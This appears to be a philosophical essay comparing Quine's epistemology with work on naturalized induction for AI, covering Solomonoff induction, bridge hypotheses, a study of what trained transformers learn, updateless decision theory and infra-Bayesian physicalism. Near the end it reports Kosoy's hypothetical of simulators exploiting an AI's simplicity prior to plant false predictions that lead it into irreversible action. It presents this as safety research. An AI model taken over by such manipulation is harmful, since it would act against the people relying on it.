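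The argument from clear ideas is better, but it also needs the premise that things a person can clearly conceive of separately can exist separately. Someone who rejects that premise can keep the certainty without accepting dualism. Dualism doesn't support the certainty any better, since a mind with no body might still misremember what it was thinking a moment ago.

Modern dualists have moved even further from the kind of dualism that worries Bensinger. He notes that many of them think a purely physical system could perform every cognitive function, and that only consciousness is something extra. Chalmers expects an account of people's cognitive structure to predict everything they say about consciousness, including Descartes' "I think, therefore I am". A dualist like this disagrees with Bensinger about consciousness, but she can easily accept that a blow to the head could stop her from reasoning,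 so she doesn't have Alice's blind spot.

The two meanings come closest in a note to *The Problem with AIXI*, where Bensinger explains why he finds the comparison with Descartes useful. He thinks that the data of a Solomonoff inductor invite comparison with qualia in Dennett's sense. Philosophers use "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red, but Dennett uses it more narrowly, for properties that people believe their experiences to have. People take these properties to be sensory, primitive and irreducible, and think they know them directly and with certainty. Certainty is therefore part of the analogy, but irreducibility causes the problem. Even if a designer made Alice only 99 percent confident of every bit it reads, it would still have no hypothesis on which Everett damages its memory.

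Alice and the inquirer in the philosopher Barry Stroud's description of the Cartesian tradition are both outside what they examine, but in different senses. Stroud (1984), in *Naturalized Epistemology*, writes that the traditional examination tries to assess all human knowledge at once, from what looks like a detached, "external" position. The inquirer gets there by declining to rely on any of her knowledge, which a person made of atoms could attempt as easily as a disembodied mind. Alice is outside the world it is trying to understand, Everett, because its only links with Everett are two streams of bits. Putting Alice inside Everett, as Bensinger proposes, would remove that separation but would not make Alice start with any science.

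### Opposite directions of reduction

Quine and Bensinger also seem to disagree about reduction. Carnap wanted to translate talk of bodies into talk of experience, and Quine argued that nobody could do it. Bensinger wants a reasoner that can make a reduction in the opposite direction, from its own experience to physics.

These positions are compatible. Nobody can translate "it rained in the night" into a list of damp smells and shiny pavements, but that is no reason to doubt that smelling something damp is an event in the nose and brain. Bensinger also rejects the direction that Carnap tried. According to *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, if designers required the link between an AI's experience and the world to be as simple as possible, the AI would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states. This is close to Hume's view of the apple. If designers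 put no limit on the link's complexity, the AI could justify absurd theories, such as that the universe is a single apricot and each of its atoms corresponds to some complex experience.

Quine and Bensinger mean different things by "reduction", however. For Quine, a successful definition shows people how to do without the term it defines. When Carnap settled in 1936 for looser rules, which stated only some of the implications between scientific sentences and observations, Quine thought Carnap had given up the last advantage his method had over psychology. Bensinger wants the AI to retain its talk of data, keep its data separate from its hypotheses, and connect the two with bridge hypotheses.

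He uses TALE-SPIN, a 1976 program that made up stories by working out what its characters would do, to show what can happen when a program has too few distinctions. In one story, Henry Ant falls into a river. The program could only represent a fall as gravity moving somebody, as one character might carry another, so it inferred that gravity was in the river too. Henry's friend Bill Bird rescued him, but gravity had no friends and could not swim, so it drowned. An AI that treated its own data as one more kind of object in the world might make similar mistakes. Linking two vocabularies while keeping both is not a true reduction by the strict standard of Quine's essay.

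Quine's later work on the mind bears more directly on Bensinger's goal. In the first of his 1980 lectures, Quine defended a demanding standard, under which a mental event qualifies as physically genuine if someone can specify it in purely physiological terms, without any mental vocabulary. This is close to the kind of self-knowledge Bensinger wants for an AI. A machine that met the standard could pick out which events in its circuits were its perceptions of red without describing them as perceptions.

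Ten years later, in *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine took a weaker position, close to the philosopher Donald Davidson's anomalous monism. On this view every mental event is a physical event, but no strict laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of physical event. Closer to Truth's *Quine's Naturalized Mind and the Demoted Phenomenal* quotes Quine's phrase "irreducibly mental ways of grouping physical states and events" and reports that by then he applied the idea even to perception.

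The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks about Fermat's Last Theorem several times over the years. Each time, her thinking is simply the physical state she is in. Those states need not have anything in particular in common with each other, or with the states of other people who think about the theorem. Quine called this view "effortless monism". Anyone who doesn't believe in disembodied spirits will agree that some bodily state accompanies each state of mind, and Quine proposes to let the mental word refer to that bodily state, whatever it turns out to be.

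Effortless monism would be of little use to an AI. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to replace its processor. It can infer that each of its past perceptions was some state of the old processor, but it also needs to know which features of those states mattered and whether the new processor will have them. To know that, it needs general links between kinds of computation and kinds of physical state. If what the later Quine said of people is right and also holds for machines, no strict laws link the two.

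Bensinger describes bridge hypotheses as uncertain and open to revision, and Davidson's view allows for rough regularities, so this objection is less serious than it would be if bridge hypotheses had to be strict laws. Machines may also be easier cases than people. Bensinger imagines an AI that examines its own transistors under a microscope and finds that each has either a positive or a negative voltage. It then only has to work out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that even some human states, such as pain, might be identifiable with kinds of neural event.

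The difficulty recurs when the hardware changes. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, another of the founding posts, suggests that a way of handling bridge hypotheses might work well in one kind of brain but fail to predict the new experiences from extending the visual cortex onto new hardware. A designer who accepted Quine's later view would have some reason to expect such failures, but she would not learn from it which hardware changes are safe.

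## The case that naturalized induction revives what Quine rejected

When Quine proposed that epistemologists turn to psychology, he chiefly wanted to replace Rudolf Carnap's work. Carnap taught Ray Solomonoff, and naturalized induction began as an attempt to repair Solomonoff's method of prediction. The AI project may therefore belong to the tradition Quine wanted to give up. If it does, his objections to Carnap may apply to it too.

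### From Carnap to Solomonoff

Quine's essay criticizes Carnap's 1928 construction of the physical world from experience. In the 1940s Carnap began another project, inductive logic, which was meant to measure, as a probability, how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis it does not entail. He identified this probability with the degree of belief a perfectly rational person would have given that evidence.

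Tom Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, explains how the early version worked. Carnap began with complete descriptions of very simple worlds. Suppose a world contains two ravens, each of which is either black (1) or not black (0). There are four possible worlds: 11, 10, 01 and 00. Carnap gives each world a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The degree to which evidence e confirms a hypothesis h is then

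c(h, e) = m(e and h) / m(e),

where m of a statement is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true.

The choice of weights determines whether anyone who uses the formula can learn. If each of the four worlds gets 1/4, seeing one black raven leaves the probability that the other is black at 1/2. With equal weights on every possible row of ravens, a reasoner could see a million black ones and still give the next one even odds. Carnap therefore rejected these weights and proposed dividing the weight equally among the possible numbers of black ravens, so that none, one and two get 1/3 each. The worlds 10 and 01 both have one black raven, so they get 1/6 each. After one black raven, the probability that the other is black is 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 1/6), which is 2/3.

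If k of the first t ravens are black, this rule puts the probability that the next one is black at (k + 1)/(t + 2). Carnap soon came to see it as one of an infinite family of rules, which differ in how much evidence it takes to outweigh the starting probabilities. After eight black ravens out of ten, the rule above gives 75 percent, while a rule that gives more weight to the starting probabilities gives 60 percent.

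Carnap's weights are effectively priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* compares them with what the philosopher David Lewis called initial credences, the beliefs of an agent that has not yet learned anything.

Solomonoff went to the University of Chicago in 1946 and majored in physics. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, names Carnap as his most important teacher there. Carnap's archive in Pittsburgh holds four pages of technical notes from March 1951 headed "R.J. Solomonoff". In his 1964 paper, Solomonoff asked how probable it is that one sequence of symbols will follow another, and put the question "in the language of Carnap", as a degree of confirmation. In his undated *Notes on Scientific Method*, he describes his method as "essentially that of Rudolf Carnap".

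Solomonoff liked Carnap's idea of going straight from data to predictions. Carnap thought scientists could, strictly speaking, do without laws, because a function that assigns a probability to every possible sequence already contains all the predictions. Solomonoff adopted this view but replaced the function. Carnap's early rules count how often each symbol has occurred and ignore the order. After 010101, which has three of each symbol, the rule above gives a probability of 4/8 that the next symbol is 0. In the toy example with three programs, Solomonoff induction gave a probability of about 94 percent.

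The new ingredient was the universal computer, which Solomonoff learned about from Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of AI research, after he left Chicago. He built his prior on it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). Sterkenburg considers computability the one thing that really sets Solomonoff's approach apart from Carnap's.

He also thinks Solomonoff simplified the ideas of his teacher, Carnap. Carnap cared about which language a scientist chooses to describe the data in, whereas Solomonoff treated data as bare symbols. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had simplified Carnap in much the same way in order to attack him. Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* credits Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin with reviving the idea that Putnam thought he had refuted. But Carnap's and Solomonoff's formalisms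 are close enough to combine. *Why Inductive Logic Needs Solomonoff Prior?* (Li 2014) puts Solomonoff's prior into Carnap's inductive logic and proves a version of one of Solomonoff's theorems there.

Sterkenburg's history is about Solomonoff, so extending it to naturalized induction is a further inference, based on Bensinger's posts. Bensinger keeps Solomonoff's framework but wants to change what the hypotheses describe, which would bring the theory closer to Carnap in one respect. Solomonoff remembered Carnap's strings of symbols as describing the entire universe, whereas the strings in Solomonoff induction and AIXI are the data that one observer receives. A naturalized inductor's hypotheses would again describe whole worlds. However, Carnap's early languages could hardly have described a reasoner, because they could do little more than attach simple properties to individuals.

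So the descent from Carnap is much better documented than any descent from Quine, and it includes a method as well as a question.

### Quine's argument against reconstruction

Carnap called his 1928 project a rational reconstruction, a formal account of how someone could build scientific claims out of experience and logic, whether or not anyone ever had. Translating scientific claims into those terms could not have made them certain, and Quine accepts that Carnap was not seeking certainty. He asks what else could justify the effort.

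Any reconstruction that made the statements of physics come out right would do, so it made no sense to ask whether one was the right one. How people actually get from stimulation to theory is a matter of fact, and Quine wonders why anyone would prefer "all this make-believe" to finding out. The one good reason he accepts is that a complete translation would show that physical concepts are dispensable. Psychologists could not supply such a translation, because nobody learned to talk about bodies by memorizing definitions in terms of sensations.

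Carnap's construction, however, does not translate anything. Quine finds the crucial gap where Carnap assigns colours and other sensory qualities to positions in space and time. Carnap lists several goals for this assignment and tells the reader to satisfy them as well as possible, revising the assignment as experience grows. Whether a spot on a table counts as red then depends on which overall assignment works best. A later experience on the other side of the room could change the answer, so no fixed set of experiences can replace the statement that the spot is red. Quine's holism explains why better instructions would not have helped.

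The looser rules that Carnap accepted in 1936 fix only part of a word's meaning. Under one standard rule, if someone puts a thing in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule doesn't cover a sugar lump that never gets wet, so nobody can use it to eliminate the word "soluble". Quine thinks this leaves only an invented history in which our ancestors introduced their words one by one under such rules. If philosophers only want to link science to experience by something short of translation, he thinks they should study how people really developed science rather than "fabricate a fictitious structure to a similar effect".

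Quine never mentions inductive logic in the essay, although Carnap's main book on it had been in print for nineteen years. But Quine's case for psychology is broad enough to cover inductive logic, because a degree of confirmation explicitly links theory to experience without translating one into the other. His remark that nobody has got further than Hume with justification also implies that Carnap's probabilities had not helped.

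Recent work on Solomonoff gives this verdict some support. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that no method of prediction can be universal, at least if a computer must be able to carry it out. Some computer scientists believe that Solomonoff's prior solves the problem of induction. Sterkenburg contrasts Solomonoff's ambition with the usual Bayesian view, on which any prior contains assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely.

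Quine's holism ruled out Carnap's translations, but it doesn't count against Solomonoff induction. Quine allowed that anyone who still hoped for something like Carnap's construction would have to work with "broad theories taken as wholes". Solomonoff induction already tests programs as wholes. Each program yields a complete sequence of data, and one wrong bit rules out the whole program. Nobody has to say which line of code caused the error, or what a single line implies about experience.

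### Why not settle for psychology?

Most of this argument doesn't apply to an AI designer. She isn't looking for certainty or trying to eliminate physical concepts, since Bensinger wants an AI that believes in physical things and counts itself among them. Quine's preference for psychology also assumes that the reasoner already exists. People had been getting from stimulation to science long before Carnap invented another way of doing it, so psychologists could study how they did it, but a machine that hasn't been built has no psychology to study.

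The charge of make-believe loses its force for the same reason. No human being ever chose a prior and then began to learn, so a theory that says people did is fiction. But an AI designer can write down a prior and switch the machine on, and the theory is then true of that machine. Quine drew a similar distinction between describing history and giving directions, and a specification for an AI gives directions. He objected to the looser kind of reconstruction partly because it had to be presented as history. He said that the strict kind, if it had worked, would have been "a set of directions" for doing with sensations and sets what people now do with talk of bodies.

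Carnap might have answered Quine in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap*, he saw his philosophy as asking how, given the available tools and scientific knowledge, "we want things to be", rather than how things are. The fact that people do something else is no objection to that aim. He also thought that a machine could in many cases calculate degrees of confirmation, though he denied that one could invent new theories. In this respect naturalized induction does revive what Quine rejected, but Quine's reason for rejecting it does not apply to the new use.

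Solomonoff's directions for prediction, however, are not useful as they stand, because nobody can follow them. A computer can approximate his probabilities more and more closely, but it cannot compute how close it has come, and to make a prediction it has to stop at some approximation. Sterkenburg points out that if the stopping rule is computable, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which will fail on some computable sequence, and that if the rule is not computable, the machine cannot be built. Any predictor that engineers build will therefore lack the property that made the ideal attractive. Solomonoff also acknowledged that even approximations "can be very difficult".

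A method that describes no existing reasoner and that no engineer can build is much closer to what Quine complained about. But Quine also allowed that formal reconstructions, like mechanical simulations, can hint at real psychological processes. On this view, Solomonoff induction would be a source of guesses about how actual learners work, which scientists would have to test.

Some researchers now use it in much this way, hoping it will help explain deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Networks may do well on new data because, like Solomonoff's prior, they favour simple patterns. Sterkenburg doubts that favouring simplicity explains even the reliability of Solomonoff's predictor. The predictor is provably reliable because it gives some weight to every computable source of data. Mathematicians can define exactly the same class of predictors without starting from program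 lengths, so it is unclear that simplicity contributes to this reliability. Any evidence that a preference for simplicity explains the success of neural networks will have to come from the networks themselves.

A designer could also try to copy human psychology, but she would have to decide what to leave out, because psychologists find illusions and fallacies as well as good habits. To decide, she would need some standard of good learning, which the formal theories are meant to provide.

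Quine's question is much more pressing for machines that already exist. Engineers do not write down a prior for a modern neural network. They choose its structure and training data, then adjust millions or billions of numbers until it predicts the data well. They often don't know how it does so, which leaves that to be discovered by studying the network, as a psychologist would study a person.

### A psychology of trained machines

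Quine's psychologists could control what a human subject saw in the laboratory, but not everything the subject had seen since birth. With a neural network, experimenters can choose its entire experience.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits as well as Johannes Kepler also arrives at something like Isaac Newton's theory. Kepler worked out the shapes of the orbits in the seventeenth century and could predict them very well. Newton later explained them with laws of force and motion that also apply to many other things.

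They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. Then they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each next position from the earlier ones. The model had 109 million adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the positions in solar systems it had not seen.

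To find out what the network had learned besides the positions, the team tested it on new tasks. Any system that generalizes beyond its data has to favour some ways of extending the data over others. This tendency is its inductive bias, the nearest thing a trained network has to a prior. The team measured it by training copies of the network a little further on small sets of examples and checking how each copy generalized to new cases.

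The researchers also tested the method in a simpler world, a line of five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network further on 100 labelled sequences. A network that keeps track of the walker's position should give both sequences the same label. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 at treating sequences with the same end point alike, and an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78. Yet the move that each network ranked most likely was always legal.

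The most revealing planetary task was predicting gravitational force. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on forces from thousands of solar systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. Three of the five did not include distance. When the researchers instead gave a simple learning method the true masses, speeds and relative positions, the search found Newton's law every time.

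It is fair to object that the task was harder than it looks. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but the positions contained almost no information about that mass, because a light planet's path hardly depends on it and the simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the additional training, which should have let the network learn the effect of the masses, leaving only the distance to vary. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements do reveal those masses. The formula they recovered from this transformer was closer to the truth than the others but still wrong, since it made the force proportional to only one of the masses and had it shrink exponentially with distance.

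Another objection is that the network did not need Newton's laws. The researchers calculated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, so a system that had learned Kepler's rules could have predicted every position without representing any forces. This objection explains the result more than it refutes it. The network learned what its training rewarded, and very accurate prediction did not require a general theory of motion.

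The experiments with the board game Othello support the same conclusion. The researchers gave networks lists of moves and tested whether the networks treated two lists as equivalent when both led to the same board. Training a transformer to predict moves barely changed its score, which was 0.70 with the training and 0.71 without it. The four other types of network improved, but all five became worse at telling different boards apart. Networks trained to reconstruct the board often got it wrong while getting the set of legal next moves exactly right. They seem to have kept track of only as much of the board as they needed to predict which moves could come next.

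A network's success at predicting its input is weak evidence that it has an accurate picture of what produces the input. This weakens the hope that a system trained only to predict will also come to understand its own place in the world. The choice of architecture also matters, since the networks that did better on the measures of inductive bias also did better on new tasks about the Othello board. Building in some theory can help as well. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 project in which researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with his laws of motion built in.

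The study's limits are just as relevant to naturalized induction. Its method works only if the experimenter already knows the correct description of the world and can compare the network with it. So this very Quinean study depends on a formal ideal that somebody has to supply before the psychology can start. The results also come from small networks with narrow training, and a different design might have found Newton's law. They show that certain ways of training did not produce the inductive bias the researchers were looking for, but not which prior a designer should choose.

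The transformer was also entirely outside the worlds it learned about, so it could not move the planets or be damaged by them. To study Bensinger's problem in this way, experimenters would have to train a system on data that depend partly on its own hardware, then test whether it accounts for that dependence in new cases.

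## What counts as evidence: sense data, sensory receptors and an agent's input

Quine and Bensinger both reject the idea that knowledge rests on a foundation of pure sensation, but this idea combines three claims. The first is that people cannot be wrong about some of their own experiences. The second is that anything scientists say about the world can be restated in terms of experience. The third is that all evidence reaches people through their senses.

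Someone can accept one of these claims without the others. Imagine a guard who watches a warehouse on a single screen. Everything she learns about the warehouse during her shift comes from the screen, so a version of the supply claim is true of her. But she can still misread the screen, and when she reports that somebody has moved the crates, she is talking about crates, not patches of light.

### What Quine kept

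In "Epistemology Naturalized", Quine gives up on deriving science with certainty from sensory evidence and on translating it into sensory terms. He still holds that all evidence for science is sensory and that people ultimately learn what words mean from sensory evidence, two principles of empiricism that he says nobody has shaken. A child, for example, learns "red" when she and the person teaching her are both looking at something red.

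Quine changes what counts as sensory evidence. The retina registers light on a two-dimensional surface, yet people see a three-dimensional scene without consciously working out the depth. Philosophers disagreed about whether the flat pattern or the scene was the real observation. Those who wanted to justify their beliefs had to choose the scene, because they could not cite evidence they were unaware of. Quine had stopped looking for that kind of justification, so he could treat the stimulation of the receptors as the input and "let consciousness fall where it may". For the same reason, he set aside the dispute over whether experience is built up from tiny points of sensation. Gestalt psychologists objected that people notice organized shapes, but Quine replied that the receptors supply the input whether people notice points or shapes.

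But scientists test theories against sentences, and activity in the retina is not a sentence. Around 1932 the Vienna Circle disagreed about what the basic sentences of science should look like. Some members wanted reports of sense impressions. Others preferred simple statements about the world, such as "A red cube is standing on the table". Neurath wanted to mention the observer as well, as in "Otto now sees a red cube on the table". They seemed to have no objective way to settle the matter.

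Quine looks for the sentences that depend most directly on the receptors, which he calls observation sentences. He defines an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of the language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation. "There is a red car outside" should pass. "The doctor's car is outside" fails, because a neighbour who knows the car and a stranger who doesn't will give different verdicts on the same view. Quine compares speakers because one person's verdict never depends only on her present stimulation, since she also has to remember the language. Making an exception for the information she needs to understand the sentence would require a line between knowing what words mean and knowing facts about the world, and Quine had long argued that there is no such line.

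The community can be wide or narrow. The philosopher N. R. Hanson pointed out that an experienced physicist sees an X-ray tube where a beginner sees a glass and metal instrument full of wires. He argued that there is no impartial observation against which to test theories. Quine answers that "That is an X-ray tube" can be an observation sentence among physicists without being one for the general public. Anyone who wants a fixed standard can take the community to be nearly all speakers of the language, leaving out exceptions such as blind people.

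On this definition, observation sentences are usually about ordinary physical objects. Quine finds it ironic that philosophers wanted observations to serve as a public test of theories and then looked for them in private experience.

### Why sense data cannot come first

The essay reads as though Quine gave up on foundations only because every attempt to build them had failed. In *Quine's Argument from Despair*, Verhaegh thinks this would be a weak argument, because a philosopher could respond by asking that basic beliefs be credible instead of certain. Verhaegh finds a better argument in what Quine wrote before and after the essay, which is that nobody can have a language of pure sensation that doesn't depend on science.

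In 1948 Quine still allowed that a language of sensation might have a claim to come first in epistemology. During the 1950s he decided that sense data are posits, just like the bodies that philosophers hoped to construct out of them. His best example is George Berkeley, who assumed in the eighteenth century that visual experience is flat and tried to explain how people get depth from it. Berkeley may have thought he got the idea from introspection, but according to Quine he got it from anatomy, because the surface of the eye is two-dimensional. Painters need training before they can see a scene as a flat arrangement of colours. Memory is no better as a source of pure sensation, since people mostly remember things and events and forget the sensations that came with them.

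Verhaegh uses a distinction from Quine's later work to answer the objection that a sentence like "Red patch now" contains no theory. An infant who has just learned to say "Fluffy cat" when a cat appears is using the whole phrase as a signal, much as an ape uses a cry. If she is taught that cats are also called *felis catus*, she will not go on to say "Fluffy *felis catus*", and she cannot take the phrase back when the animal turns out to be a toy. An adult can do both, because she also uses the word "cat" in many other sentences. Nobody could build a science on the infant's phrase, which is free of theory, because it has no parts that could also appear in a theory. The adult's sentence can support or contradict a theory only because she has already learned a good deal about objects.

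Quine's argument about the infant applies to a computer's input, but his argument about Berkeley does not. Engineers can point to the string of bits that a camera sends to a processor, and nobody had to infer the format of those bits from the anatomy of an eye. The string exists whether or not the machine has any theory. But like the infant's cry, a string such as 0110 has no bearing on cats until something connects it to a theory that mentions cats.

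### The three claims applied to machines

Solomonoff induction accepts a modest form of the certainty claim, since, like Alice, it never questions the bits it has received.

The translation claim is true of Solomonoff induction, in a way that Quine might have recognized. He agreed with Peirce that a theory's meaning lies in the difference its truth would make to possible experience, but only for a large enough block of theory, not a single sentence. A program is such a block, and we can check only its output. Two programs might print the same data forever, one by simulating atoms and the other without simulating anything. They may differ in length, but no observation could distinguish them. The supply claim is true by definition, since the method has no source of evidence other than its input.

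Bensinger wants to change all three. In this proposal, the agent can revise its beliefs about what its data are, its hypotheses include more than predictions of its input, and some of its evidence may come from inside the machine. Bridge hypotheses connect the agent's data to the world.

### Cai's two hypotheses

Bensinger illustrates bridge hypotheses with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai receives data as colours, four at a time: cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta; cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow; cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta; cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow. Cai has to predict the next four.

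Cai assumes that its world is a grid of nine tiles, each white, black or gray, and that each tile changes according to the tiles directly beside, above and below it. It also assumes that it is the black tile in the middle, so only four tiles can affect it directly. It guesses that the four colours in each group come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

According to Hypothesis A, a black tile looks cyan, a white one looks yellow and a gray one looks magenta. The first group of colours then means the southern tile was black, the western and northern tiles were white, and the eastern tile was gray. The eastern tile must then have alternated between white and gray, so Hypothesis A needs laws that account for this. Hypothesis B has a more complicated rule for turning tiles into colours and much simpler laws. Both fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different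 colours in future.

An invented case shows how such a trade is possible. Suppose Cai's eastern sensor alternates between reporting magenta and yellow, whether or not the tile in front of it changes. The laws no longer have to explain the alternation, because the sensor produces it. Cai's only evidence is the colours, so it cannot check directly whether the tile is changing.

If the prior penalizes length, the choice between hypotheses depends on how the designer counts bits. To use invented numbers, suppose Hypothesis A takes 40 bits to describe its physics and 10 to describe its bridge, while Hypothesis B takes 18 and 30. The totals are 50 and 48 bits. Since each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, Cai favours B by 4 to 1. If the designer is more suspicious of complicated bridges and counts each bridge bit as 1.5, the totals become 55 and 63, and Cai favours A by 256 to 1. The two hypotheses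 tie when a bridge bit counts as 1.1.

Cai's past data fit both hypotheses equally well, so they cannot show which is right. Future data will distinguish the two, but Cai may have to act before then. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger gives the danger of getting these relative penalties wrong as one reason he finds bridge hypotheses awkward.

The example is a small case of Quine's holism. Predicting which colours will come next requires both a description of nine tiles and a rule for turning tiles into colours, since neither implies a prediction alone. If the prediction fails, either the description or the rule may be wrong.

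It also resembles the assignment of colours to places, the step at which Carnap's construction broke down. Verhaegh explains that Carnap could not do this one place at a time because some colours that people see come from hallucinations or disturbances in the eye, and the only way to identify them is to check whether they fit with everything else the person has seen. Cai has the same problem when it sees an unexpected flash of magenta, which could come from a gray tile or a faulty sensor.

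So Quine had already described the difficulty that bridge hypotheses create, and Bensinger could have learned from him that no rule would translate each colour separately. Quine's holism, however, includes no method for weighing a simple theory of the world against a simple account of one's eyes. People do this without putting a number on either, but Cai needs the number, and at 1.1 a small change in it reverses the decision.

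### Finding the data from the inside

Quine's experimenter has an easier task than Cai. She controls the light that enters the subject's eye and hears what the subject says about the world, so she knows which physical events are the input. Her own science also came from the stimulation of her receptors, but she already knows she has eyes when she takes up epistemology, so she never has to work out where her receptors are from unlabelled data.

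People once had to find out about their brains. In Bensinger's account, they opened the heads of people who looked like them, put a large gray organ under a microscope and saw a fine mesh of connected blobs. They guessed that the organ processed information and concluded that a similar one in their own heads was doing their thinking. Most of this is the kind of science Quine recommended. The last step is different because it connects the investigator's own thoughts to a particular object in the world. Quine could leave that step out because all his readers had already taken it, but a designer has to make sure that the AI can take it.

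Besides linking colours to tiles, bridge hypotheses can connect a decision to the movement that follows it, or identify a sensation with a hardware state. They also apply to data with no outside cause. Bensinger suggests that an AI might sense how much of its memory it is using. This would be evidence about the world, because it would show that the world contains a machine with at least that much memory. Similarly, a person who longs to have children could infer from the longing alone that she may be the product of evolution.

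Such evidence is hard to fit into Quine's account, because he placed the input at the surface of the body and a memory gauge responds to nothing outside the machine. Calling the gauge another receptor would save the supply claim but make it trivial, since anything that changed the AI's beliefs would then count as a sense. For people, the claim is not trivial, because it rules out telepathy. Bensinger is less concerned with where evidence comes from than with whether it varies with the facts. He regards introspection as fallible, like sensation, and thinks an AI might be much better at it than people are.

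The community's role is even harder to carry over. Quine counts a sentence as an observation if all speakers agree on it, and Cai has nobody to agree with. Its report of magenta in the fourth position is the kind of private impression that Quine excluded. A designer could make copies of Cai, but copies with the same faulty sensor would agree on the same mistakes. Agents with different sensors would be a better check, but they would first have to work out that they were looking at the same tiles, and each would need its own bridge hypothesis to do that.

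Quine's speakers also get from each other a link between observation and theory, which Cai lacks. They learn "cat" in the presence of cats and later use the same word in biology. For Quine, observations are relevant to theories because the two share words. Cai's data and hypotheses have no words in common. Bensinger points out that painting the hypothetical tiles cyan, yellow and magenta would not help, because Cai would still have to connect the cyan it perceives with the cyan it supposes a tile to have.

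### Wei Dai's alternative

Bensinger asked whether an agent could do without bridge hypotheses. An agent needs something that brings in new information, or it would have only fixed memories, and something that the information changes, or it would have no expectations. If it had both but no bridge between them, it would collect data and never learn from them. The only proposal he knew of that might avoid the problem was updateless decision theory, which he said he did not understand well enough to judge.

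An agent that follows this theory never revises its probabilities. It considers every policy it could adopt, where a policy gives an action for each possible input. It picks the policy that does best across the worlds it considers possible, weighted by its prior, and then looks up the action for the input it receives.

Wei Dai, who proposed the theory, told Bensinger that the problem he was describing might already be solved. Mathematical facts have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, implies that no computer will ever find a counterexample to it. A decision procedure's output for a given input is also a mathematical fact, so it has consequences wherever something in the world carries out that procedure. An agent that could reason well about such consequences could ask how each possible world would turn out if its own procedure gave one answer or another, without needing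 a special kind of hypothesis about its experiences. Wei Dai argued that any intelligent machine will need this ability anyway to use mathematics to predict how physical things behave.

Yudkowsky replied that this reduced one part of one part of the problem to another unsolved problem. Nobody had a method for reasoning about mathematical facts the way Wei Dai's agent would have to. The theory also did not specify which worlds the prior should include, or how the agent would recognize its own procedure inside one of them.

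Wei Dai did not see why the boundary of the senses was a problem, since engineers could convert the sensors' output into a standard digital format and pass that to the agent. Yudkowsky asked what would happen when the agent acquired a new sensor.

Suppose an agent reads 0 or 1 from a single sensor and answers with 0 or 1. It has four possible policies: always answer 0, always answer 1, copy the reading or reverse it. With a second such sensor, it can receive four different inputs and has sixteen policies. Four of them ignore the new sensor, and the agent's original calculation doesn't cover the twelve that use it. Yudkowsky thought that one could treat the improved machine as a new agent built by the old one, but that doing so would raise further unsolved problems. He found it more natural to give an AI bridge hypotheses that let it treat any event in its memory as an observation.

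### Starting from physics

Kosoy and Appel offer a more developed alternative in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They agree with Bensinger that an agent should not treat itself as separate from the world, but they think bridge rules create their own problems.

A bridge rule may take more bits to describe than the laws of physics. If so, an agent that prefers simple hypotheses is applying that preference to something complex. Before it has any evidence, such an agent considers itself about as likely to be a robot as a cloud of dust in space, because the descriptions needed to locate them are about the same length.

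Another problem arises when somebody throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. The agent could add to its physics a rule that the strength of electromagnetism changes whenever all the pixels are black. No physicist would take this rule seriously, but it adds only a few bits to a theory written in terms of the agent's input, so it keeps a substantial probability. In terms of particles, the blackening of one particular camera is extremely complicated to describe. This supports Quine's view that sensations should not come first, and it adds a practical reason. An agent whose basic vocabulary describes its own input will give too much credence to theories in which that input is special.

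Vanessa Kosoy gave a third reason in her interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Beings in a simpler universe might want to influence an AI in ours. They could simulate everything it sees and store the results somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of particles. If this made the bridge rule 100 bits shorter, that alone would make the AI count the simulation as 2^100 times more likely. The simulators could then insert a false prediction that led the AI to do something irreversible. Kosoy admits this sounds absurd, but she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. The arithmetic is the same as in Cai's case, with more bits saved. The rest of the argument depends on whether the prior includes such universes and whether anyone in them would have a reason to run the simulation.

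Kosoy and Appel's agent begins with a description of the world that, like a physicist's, gives no special place to an observer. Each of its hypotheses covers the history of the physical world and the outputs of computer programs together. The two are linked, as when a calculator works out 7 × 9 and the number on its screen depends on the answer.

The agent works with a set of probability distributions instead of assigning a single probability to each possibility, and it judges a policy by the distribution under which that policy does worst. Researchers call this approach infra-Bayesian. Kosoy told one reader that the theory needs it because an ordinary Bayesian version would imply that more or less every program is always running. The agent has to be deeply uncertain about what a program will output before it can meaningfully ask whether the world is running that program.

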